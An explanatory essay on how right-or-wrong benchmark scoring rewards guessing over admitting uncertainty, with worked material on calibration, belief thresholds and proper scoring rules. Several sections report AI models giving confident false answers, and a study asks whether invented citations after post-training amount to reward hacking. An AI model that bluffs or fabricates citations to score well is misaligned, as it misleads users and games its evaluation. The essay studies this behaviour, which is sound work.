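# Binary tests and real-world uncertainty in the evaluation of AI systems

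## What is a binary test, and what uncertainty does it leave out?

A binary test marks each answer right or wrong and reports the share of right answers. Most standard tests of large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work this way. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions, usually with an answer key, that let developers compare models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Only one gave any credit to an answer that admitted uncertainty, and it gave very little. The binary format is attractive because it is cheap and because two people who mark the same short answers will usually reach the same total.

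The limits of a binary test appear when someone has to act on an answer. A multiple-choice item might ask which of four symptoms a certain drug can cause, and a model that picks dizziness, the right answer, earns the mark. A model could answer many such items correctly and still be of little use to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe that drug to a woman of eighty who lives alone and fell last winter. The doctor already knows that the drug can cause dizziness, but needs to know how likely it is at the patient's age and dose, how much harm another fall would do, and whether the trials behind the warning included anyone like her.

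### Three places where a format can be binary

In a test, the question, the reply or the mark can be binary. A question is binary when it has only two possible outcomes, such as whether a patient feels dizzy within a month of starting a drug. A reply is binary when the respondent must pick one side and add nothing. A mark is binary when the grader can record only right or wrong.

A test can be binary in one respect, such as its possible outcomes, and graded in another, such as its scoring. "Will she feel dizzy within a month?" has two possible outcomes, yet a sensible reply might be "15%". The marker can score that forecast by its distance from what happened. One method codes the outcome as 1 or 0 and squares the difference, so a forecast of 15% scores 0.0225 if she stays well and 0.7225 if she does not, and lower is better. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast has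 the best expected score. Another marker might read every forecast below 50% as "no" and mark it right or wrong, so 15% and 49% would get the same mark. Conversely, a question about someone's birthday has 366 possible answers, but most tests would mark the reply either right or wrong.

The term "binary test" refers only to how responses are graded. Kalai and colleagues formally define a binary grader as one that gives every response either 0 or 1, and gives 0 to every response that declines to answer. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a false answer, which gives a model a reason to guess.

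### What a right-or-wrong mark can hide

A binary mark can leave out how confident the answerer was, how serious an error would be, how large an outcome was, and any doubt about the answer key.

Suppose two models both answer "dizziness" to a test question. One has strong grounds for the answer, while the other considered dizziness only slightly more likely than nausea. A binary test marks both correct. The second model will probably score lower over a long test, but a user can't tell from its total which answers it was unsure of.

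Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Reiter describes a program that summarises a consultation between a doctor and a patient. If the summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care. If it wrongly reports that the patient's wife was vomiting, the error probably has no consequences. Reiter concludes that a system with more errors overall can be the better one if fewer of them do damage, even though a count of right answers would rank it lower.

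The size of an outcome is a property of the event, separate from any mistake in predicting it. "The patient felt dizzy" is true of a woman who steadied herself on a chair and of one who broke her hip. A correct prediction of "yes" does not distinguish between these cases, and the doctor would want to know which it was.

Finally, the answer key itself may be open to doubt. Reiter describes a basketball report that credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Readers disagreed about whether the sentence was false because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. He also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". If a marker has to mark such statements right or wrong, the score won't show that the answer was uncertain. Even an undisputed fact can mislead. Another report gave a player's points correctly but placed the sentence where most readers would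 assume he played for the wrong team.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence is how probable a person or model considers a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers often call it credence. The outcome of a single claim is only a loose check on confidence, because a claim held at 70% may turn out true or false without showing that 70% was a mistake. A proper check requires many claims and measures calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. If confidence is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims held at 70% should turn out true.

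The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. A weak requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's much stricter requirement is that, among days given the same forecast, the share of rainy days match that forecast. The invented figures below show two forecasters over 100 days.

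| Forecast of rain | Days with that forecast | Rainy days, forecaster A | Rainy days, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 (25%) |
| 30% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |
| 70% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| 90% | 10 | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| Average 36% | 100 | 36 (36%) | 36 (36%) |

Both forecasters pass the weak requirement, but only A passes Dawid's. When B announces a 90% chance of rain, it rains half the time, so anyone who cancels a picnic because of B's forecast is overestimating the chance of rain. However, a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be rainy. A third forecaster who announced 36% every day would also be calibrated over this period, but would be no help in choosing a day for the picnic.

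Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is a crude but useful way to express low confidence, and a headline score can hide it completely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model's share of correct answers was two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

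Partial knowledge falls between knowing an answer and having no idea. Someone who cannot give the date of an event may still know that it happened in autumn, which rules out about three quarters of the year. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast "Sometime in autumn" with the bluff "September 30". If the answer key accepts only an exact date, the honest answer gets no credit, while the bluff gets credit if it happens to be right.

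### Uncertainty, missing knowledge and chance

Someone can be ignorant of something without being uncertain about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a teacher who announces a surprise test for the following week. No student knows which day it will be. Those who heard the announcement know that they do not know the day, and can prepare. A student who missed the announcement is just as ignorant of the day, but has no uncertainty about it because they do not know there is a test.

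Language models sometimes guess when they lack the knowledge to answer. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and none of the replies expressed uncertainty. A little knowledge can make it harder for a model to judge whether to answer. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

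Uncertainty can come from chance as well as from missing knowledge. Before a fair coin is tossed, the chance of heads is one half. Once it has landed and is covered by a hand, the outcome is fixed, but an onlooker should still be 50% confident of heads. Most exam questions are like the covered coin. The answer, such as a person's birthday, is already fixed, and better knowledge would move an answerer's confidence towards 0 or 1. Whether a patient will feel dizzy next month may depend partly on chance, like a coin that has not yet been tossed. If so, a doctor who knew everything that anyone could know today might still have to say 15%, and a test that accepted only a plain "no" would require more certainty than is possible. Philosophers disagree about whether single events of this sort have objective chances, but the practical distinction between what study could settle and what it could not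 holds either way.

### Outright belief and the Lockean thesis

Philosophers draw a similar contrast between believing a claim and having a degree of confidence in it. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* describes the traditional view that a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or withhold belief. These attitudes resemble answering "yes", answering "no" and abstaining. But Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with a confidence of about 0.9999 in the first and only 0.9 in the second. Calling both of these beliefs leaves out the difference in confidence.

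The simplest way to connect the two pictures is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after some remarks by John Locke. It holds that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have sufficiently high confidence in it. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, reports little agreement on the threshold beyond its being somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Some philosophers let it vary with the stakes, so that belief requires more confidence where a mistake would be more serious. The doctor might believe with 90% confidence that a patient will like the taste of a syrup, but want far more confidence before believing that the patient is not allergic to it.

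A threshold of this kind turns confidence into a yes-or-no verdict. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed how reasoning from such verdicts can go wrong. One example is a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, where the threshold for belief is 0.99.

1. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 999/1,000, or 0.999. That is above the threshold, so it is rational to believe that ticket 1 will lose.
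2. The same holds for ticket 2, ticket 3 and every other ticket up to the thousandth.
3. If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it seems rational to believe both together. Applying this again and again leads to the belief that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. The rules guarantee a winner, so it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win. The two beliefs contradict each other.

Raising the threshold does not remove the contradiction. At a threshold of 0.9999, a lottery with 10,000 tickets still produces it, and a large enough lottery will produce it for any threshold below 1.

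The probabilities themselves contain no contradiction. The probability that the first *k* tickets all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000. For ten tickets it is 0.99, exactly at the threshold. For eleven it is 0.989, which is too low for belief, and for all thousand it is 0. Someone who records only the verdict "will lose" for each ticket discards the probabilities that would have shown this decline.

The loss in the lottery example also occurs in ordinary writing. Suppose a model writes a medical summary containing twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so a reader who reasonably accepts every claim has probably accepted at least one that is false. For the whole summary to be 95% likely to be free of error, each claim would need to be about 99.7% likely to be true. If the claims instead all came from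 one source and were either all true or all false, the summary would be 95% likely to be free of error. The probability of each claim is therefore not enough to determine the reliability of the summary.

An author can believe every statement in a book and still expect some of them to be wrong. Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface to his 1952 mathematics textbook for the errors it must contain, though he presumably believed each statement in it. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. In 1965, the logician D. C. Makinson based the preface paradox on Wilder's apology.

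### Replies to the paradox

Kyburg himself rejected step 3. He held that a person can rationally believe each of many claims without believing all of them together. The example of the twenty claims makes this view attractive, because the risk that at least one claim is false grows as claims are added. The drawback is that the person then holds a set of beliefs that they know cannot all be true.

Raising the threshold for belief to complete certainty also avoids the contradiction, but very few beliefs would then qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, someone certain that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth US president should accept a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million dollars if he was not. Most people who believe he was would refuse the bet, which suggests that they are not certain.

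Several philosophers have tried to keep a lower threshold and make an exception for claims that undermine one another, as the lottery claims do. But the exception is far too wide, because it covers every claim that is less than certain. If A is any probable but uncertain claim, then for each ticket in a large lottery, the statement "either A is false or this ticket loses" is highly probable. Together with A, these statements entail that no ticket wins. A therefore belongs to a set of claims that undermine one another, and the rule forbids believing it.

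Hannes Leitgeb instead requires belief to be stable, meaning that one's confidence must stay high whatever one learns, as long as it is compatible with one's other beliefs. The claim that ticket 1 will lose a lottery fails this condition, because learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would reduce confidence in the claim to one half. But some claims that a doctor ought to be able to believe also fail. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a probability of 1/2 of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. The probability that the patient will die within the year is above 0.999, but Leitgeb's condition still does not allow the doctor to believe it.

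Lara Buchak holds that whether a belief is justified depends on the kind of evidence as well as the degree of confidence. In an example of hers that Jackson quotes, a phone has vanished from a room that held only Jake and Barbara, and the owner's only evidence is a supposed statistic that men are ten times more likely to steal phones. The statistic supports a confidence of about 0.91 that Jake took the phone, but Buchak holds that the owner still should not believe he did, because nothing points to Jake in particular. A court would probably not convict him on the statistic alone. If she is right, a confidence threshold isn't enough to determine when belief is justified, since a different kind of evidence could support the same 0.91 and justify belief.

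Richard Jeffrey was willing to give up outright belief and work only with degrees of confidence, in which case the paradox does not arise. In practice, though, people cannot keep track of every small possibility of error at every step of their reasoning. Julia Staffel, among others, argues that outright belief exists to let them set some of those possibilities aside. For example, a doctor takes it for granted that the name on a patient's chart is correct, but uses percentages for the patient's risk of a fall.

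## Why does right-or-wrong scoring reward guessing?

A binary test gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing instead of abstaining, and it gains a point if the guess is right. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in a September 2025 preprint, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026.

Guessing raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it. Over 1,000 such questions, a guesser can expect to score about three points and make about 997 false statements. A model that says "I don't know" 1,000 times scores zero, so a binary test ranks it below the guesser.

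The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that there are finitely many plausible answers and that at least one would be marked correct. At least one answer must then have a chance above zero of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. A search engine does not change this, because a model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails to settle the question.

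The value of a guess depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that random guessing beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, even for a model with no relevant knowledge. With four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average. On an open-ended question, a random answer earns almost nothing, so a model needs some relevant knowledge to gain much by guessing.

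### The threshold for answering

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p), so answering beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

1. Answering beats abstaining when p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0.
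2. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L.
3. Dividing by 1 + L gives p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold, t, is L/(1 + L). To get the best expected score, a model should answer when its probability of being right is above t and abstain when it is below. The table gives the threshold for four penalties and applies each to an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score of a 60% answer | Better choice |
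|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Plain accuracy is the first row, where the threshold is zero and any chance of being right justifies an answer.

A test designer can also choose the confidence threshold t first and calculate the penalty L from it, using L = t/(1 − t). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before they answer, uses a penalty of 4, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

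A test can give partial credit for abstentions instead of penalizing errors. With a threshold of 0.75, it could give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so both scoring schemes create the same incentives. Some school exams have used one version or the other for decades.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

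The two OpenAI models described earlier show how little it takes to change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was two points ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but made far more errors. Subtracting L points for each wrong answer from the number of right ones gives these scores per 100 questions:

- o4-mini: 24 − 75L
- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 − 26L

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The scores are equal when L ≈ 0.04, and any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini but got only two more right. A user who minds a wrong answer even a twentieth as much as they value a right one should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini.

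With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both. The newer model beats that program only if the penalty is below 22/26, or about 0.85. It outscores o4-mini at almost any penalty, but whether either model is worth consulting on questions this hard depends on how much harm an error would do.

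Kalai and colleagues later reran both models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The gap in accuracy was wider than before, but any penalty per wrong answer above 4.6/56, or about 0.08, would still put GPT-5-mini ahead.

### How common is binary scoring?

Kalai and colleagues took the ten benchmarks in their survey from four leaderboards, most of which they consulted in June 2025. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each cover a single benchmark. SWE-bench tests models on fixing faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

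Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". It uses a language model to mark replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a wrong guess may score higher than admitting uncertainty. The instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem. An "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4. WildBench and three of the other benchmarks also use language models as markers, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, so a guess can earn credit even when it is wrong.

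The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. Some less prominent tests do give credit for abstaining. The full HELM collection, for example, includes a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the text does not show who was responsible.

Scoring has changed somewhat since the survey. As of November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis compiled its well-known index from nine evaluations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience, contributed 10% of the index through accuracy and another 5% through a measure of how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Four others, which together made up 45% of the index, still counted only whether an attempt succeeded.

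### Does scoring shape models, or only describe them?

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim about where false answers first come from, which scoring cannot explain. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not read. The paper proves that a well-calibrated model will make errors on such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Someone who catches 100 butterflies and finds 20 species represented by a single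 specimen can expect about a fifth of future catches to be new species. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. It does not explain every false answer, since models also invent references to books and articles, even though texts tend to mention real ones more than once.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and truthful, a stage called post-training. The model could learn at this stage to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Models often don't, and Kalai and colleagues blame scoring. They argue that developers try many kinds of data and training methods and keep whatever scores well. If two versions of a model know the same things and only one guesses, the one that guesses scores higher and is more likely to be kept. This influence is indirect, and in OpenAI's announcement of the preprint they wrote that evaluations "do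 not directly cause hallucinations", the usual name for confident falsehoods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes this selection from a more direct route, in which developers use a benchmark's right-or-wrong marks as the reward during training.

The argument about selection depends on what a developer would gain, and Kalai and colleagues have evidence of this. They tested a simple remedy on four leading models, having each model answer a question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four, but so did accuracy, which dropped from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judged the remedy by accuracy alone would reject it. It is harder to establish whether developers have actually rejected such remedies for this reason.

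Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of incentives in models that anyone can download. The study compared versions of the same models from before and after post-training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The share of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Explicitly asking for citations made the post-trained versions invent far more, but did not have this effect on the earlier versions as a group.

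Those results fit the idea that developers had rewarded answers for looking well supported. But a model that has learned to follow instructions might also produce references when asked. To separate incentives from ignorance, Naboulsi included some questions whose answers lay in real but little-known works and others for which no correct citation existed. A model would struggle to supply a real citation in either case, so a difference between the two would point to incentives. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase invented citations most where the incentive to invent them was strongest. Neither the original twelve models nor the expanded set of fifteen showed this pattern. The study had an estimated 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect with twelve models and 83% with fifteen, so the result is evidence against the prediction but does not rule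 it out.

Naboulsi says rewards are "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause of the invented citations. Proof would require training copies of one model under different rewards and comparing the results. That experiment would test the effect of rewards in training, but not the influence of public leaderboards on developers.

Models may also bluff because many developers train them on human ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This pressure would remain even if every benchmark changed its scoring. Models can also improve for reasons other than scoring. In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the researcher Velldal attributes recent progress mainly to web search and other tools.

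Recent scores on AA-Omniscience leave it unclear how strongly binary scoring discourages abstention. The test reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at its release in late 2025. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed two models from Google's next generation, Gemini 4, at 4%. Developers can evidently make a model much readier to abstain while many prominent tests still give no credit for it, which suggests that binary scoring is a weaker obstacle than Kalai and colleagues fear. But AA-Omniscience itself penalises errors and counts towards a prominent index, so Google may have been responding to the kind of incentive they recommend. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions in October 2026.

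### Could a model abstain if it had a reason to?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation entirely. They trace hallucination to the transformer, the design behind current language models, which produces text by continuing statistical patterns. They argue that such a model has no internal record of what it knows and must always produce some continuation, so it cannot weigh answering against staying silent. They conclude that changing the rewards will alter only the style of its errors. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any that fail, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

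Part of this objection is easy to answer, since "I don't know" is a continuation that a model can produce. The harder part is whether a model can tell when to produce it, and the second SimpleQA run provides some evidence. When Kalai and colleagues let GPT-5-mini decide whether to answer, it answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When they told it to guess if unsure, it answered nearly all the questions. The extra answers, about 62 per 100 questions, raised the number of right answers by only about 6, a success rate of roughly 9%. The model had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. More than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, but a model with no usable information about its own knowledge would have done about equally well on the questions it chose to answer and the ones it skipped.

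An external checker may still be the better safeguard wherever a suitable database exists, but its success does not show that incentives have no effect.

### Would users accept a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, raised a different, commercial worry about OpenAI's proposal: "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know* quotes the remark from Science magazine. According to Science Norway, Xing has argued that a chatbot that checked its own confidence might begin about a third of its replies with "I don't know", and that users would abandon it.

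The proportion depends on the threshold. A company could set a low threshold for trivia and a high one for drug doses. When a model's confidence is low, it can still give an answer labelled as tentative. But Xing's objection also strengthens part of the case against binary scoring. If people leave a chatbot that answers "I don't know" and stay with one that guesses confidently, perhaps because they rarely check its answers, they in effect reward guessing, as a binary test does. Better benchmarks would then remove only one of the pressures on developers.

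The low rates for Gemini 4 show that a company will sell a model that can decline to answer, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tells each model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, and few users add such an instruction.

### The case for plain accuracy

Accuracy is still used partly because it is easy to compute and hard to dispute. Anyone with the answer key can recompute it, and nobody has to agree on how bad an error is. A score that penalizes errors depends on that judgment, so a developer whose model does badly at a penalty of 3 can argue that 1 would have been fairer. Kalai and colleagues accept that if a test does not state its penalty, no model will be best at every level of caution unless it is always right.

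Penalties can also produce odd rankings. In November 2025, the main score on AA-Omniscience was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though no real model came close to abstaining on everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They also report accuracy, which lets readers compare the results with those of other benchmarks.

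Forcing everyone to guess can reveal knowledge that abstentions would hide, provided the test has many questions. For example, two students might take a test of 100 questions with four options each. One can rule out two options every time, while the other knows nothing. If both guess throughout, the first will score about 50 and the second about 25, a gap too large to attribute to luck. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, neither student would be confident enough to answer, and both would score zero.

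Comparing models by accuracy is fair only if they guess to the same extent. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini trailed o4-mini by 4.6 percentage points when Kalai and colleagues gave no instructions about guessing. When they told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% of its answers right against 20.2% for o4-mini. The original ranking had reflected the models' willingness to guess as well as their knowledge. A test designer who wants accuracy to measure knowledge can tell every model to guess, and one who leaves the choice to the model can publish the shares of wrong answers and abstentions beside the share of right ones. SimpleQA already sorts replies into those three groups, so publishing all three would require no extra marking.

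## Can yes-or-no decisions add up to a measure of graded confidence?

Two forecasters predict a long series of events, each of which has a 90% chance of happening. One gives every event a probability of 90%, and the other gives every event 55%. If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", both will be right about 90% of the time, and a longer series will not reveal the difference in their confidence.

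Brier scores distinguish a 90% forecast from a 55% forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Suppose each event has a 90% chance of happening. A 90% forecast misses by 0.1 when the event happens and by 0.9 when it does not, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A 55% forecast has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.45² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 0.21.

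The difference matters to a user who acts only when the probability is above 80%. This user acts on every 90% forecast and is right nine times in ten, but never acts on the 55% forecasts and so misses every event that happens. Someone who acts on any probability above 50% would do equally well with either forecaster. A yes-or-no decision at a single threshold therefore discards most of the information about a forecaster's confidence, but decisions at every threshold from 0 to 1 together recover it. The Brier score is twice the average loss from these decisions.

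### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A proper scoring rule, under which no forecast beats the honest one on average, is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. Let p be the forecaster's true confidence and s the forecast they announce. Their expected score is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²
= (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, and (s − p)² is zero only when s equals p.

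The second line also helps with interpreting Brier scores. Hoessly (2026) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that moving a perfect forecast by ε adds ε² to the expected score, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01. The other term, p(1 − p), remains even when the forecast is perfect. Perfect forecasts score 0.25 if every patient has a 50% risk, but 0 if half the patients are certain to fall ill and the rest are certain not to. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within one population, because a good model of unpredictable patients can score worse than a poor model of predictable ones.

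Some natural-looking scores are not proper. Suppose a forecast s is scored by its absolute difference from the outcome, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who is 90% confident then has an expected score of 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s, or 0.9 − 0.8s, which is lowest at s = 1, so she does best by reporting certainty. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives a stranger case, in which a ball is drawn from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total error of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while the honest forecast of one third for each colour has a total error of 4/3.

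Many different scoring rules are strictly proper. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to score school tests so that a student could maximise their score only by reporting their true confidence. They found the condition that such a rule must meet on a question with two possible answers, and a way to generate practically endless rules that meet it. Choosing among them requires some idea of what the forecasts will be used for.

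### From a decision to a threshold

In Levinstein's main example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit of comfort when it rains and 2 when it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 when it rains and nothing when it stays dry. She loses at least 1 when it rains whatever she does, so her decision can affect only the remaining 3. The avoidable loss is therefore 2 for a false alarm (taking the umbrella on a dry day) and 3 for a miss (leaving it at home on a rainy day).

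Dividing both numbers by their total gives a loss of 2/5 for a false alarm and 3/5 for a miss. Any choice between acting and not acting on a yes-or-no event can be described by two losses that add up to 1, as long as each action is better in one of the two cases. Call the loss from a false alarm c and the loss from a miss 1 − c. If the event has probability p, the average loss is c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from not acting. Acting has the smaller average loss when p is greater than c, so c is also the user's threshold for acting. Alice should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 40%. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 5% risk considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation gives the threshold for answering a test question instead of abstaining, L/(1 + L).

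Here is what the two forecasters' predictions would cost users with different thresholds, when the true probability is 90%.

| User's threshold (c) | Decision and expected cost with the 90% forecast | Decision and expected cost with the 55% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Act, 0.05 | Act, 0.05 |
| 0.6 | Act, 0.06 | Do not act, 0.36 |
| 0.8 | Act, 0.08 | Do not act, 0.18 |
| 0.95 | Do not act, 0.045 | Do not act, 0.045 |

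The forecasts lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between 0.55 and 0.9.

### Averaging over every threshold

A test designer often does not know who will use a forecast. Suppose, then, that each user acts when the forecast s is at least their threshold c, and that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

1. If the event does not happen, every user with a threshold up to s has acted and pays c. The average cost is ∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.
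2. If the event happens, every user with a threshold above s has failed to act and pays 1 − c. The average cost is ∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.
3. The Brier score is s² in the first case and (1 − s)² in the second, so the average cost is half the Brier score in both.

The 90% forecasts therefore give this mixed group of users a loss of 0.045 per event, and the 55% forecasts give them a loss of about 0.106. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the result without the factor of one half, although the last line of their proof contains the missing factor of 2. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, include it. Omitting the factor cannot change a ranking, but it doubles the estimated loss for anyone who reads a Brier score as a loss.

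The derivation also explains why the Brier score squares errors. A forecast that is too low by ε misleads only users whose thresholds fall in the gap of width ε between the forecast and the true probability. A user whose threshold is close to the true probability loses almost nothing by deciding wrongly, while a user at the far end of the gap loses ε, so the average loss is ε/2. Multiplying the gap's width by this average gives ε²/2. For the 55% forecaster, the gap is 0.35 wide and the extra loss is about 0.061, the difference between 0.106 and 0.045.

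Different thresholds can have different weights. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one general method of comparing forecasters includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds, and every set of weights gives a proper scoring rule. The rule is strictly proper if no stretch of thresholds has zero weight. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* traces this integral form to Shuford and colleagues and credits Schervish with generalising it.

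Levinstein uses this result to explain how to choose a score. The weight on a threshold should reflect how likely the user is to face a decision at that threshold and how much is at stake. Alice's decision about her umbrella and a decision about a large insurance policy might have the same threshold, but a mistake about the insurance would be far more serious and should count for more.

### Log loss and accuracy

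The other common strictly proper score is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It results from weighting each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01.

- If the event does not happen, the weighted cost is ∫₀ˢ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − s).
- If the event happens, it is ∫ₛ¹ 1/c dc = −ln s.

The weight has no upper limit near 0 and 1, so the penalty for misplaced confidence has no upper limit either. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a log loss of 4.6, a forecast of 99.9% has a log loss of 6.9, and a forecast of 100% has an infinite log loss. By contrast, the Brier score for a single event is never worse than 1.

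*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the Brier score and log loss can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. In an example that Hoessly discusses, a patient has a 10% risk of some event, and one model forecasts 0% while another forecasts 25%. The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.10 against 0.1125, because it is closer to the true risk. But its expected log loss is infinite, against about 0.40 for the 25% forecast. A doctor who would act at a 5% risk is safer with the 25% forecast, and log loss gives that threshold much more weight than the Brier score does.

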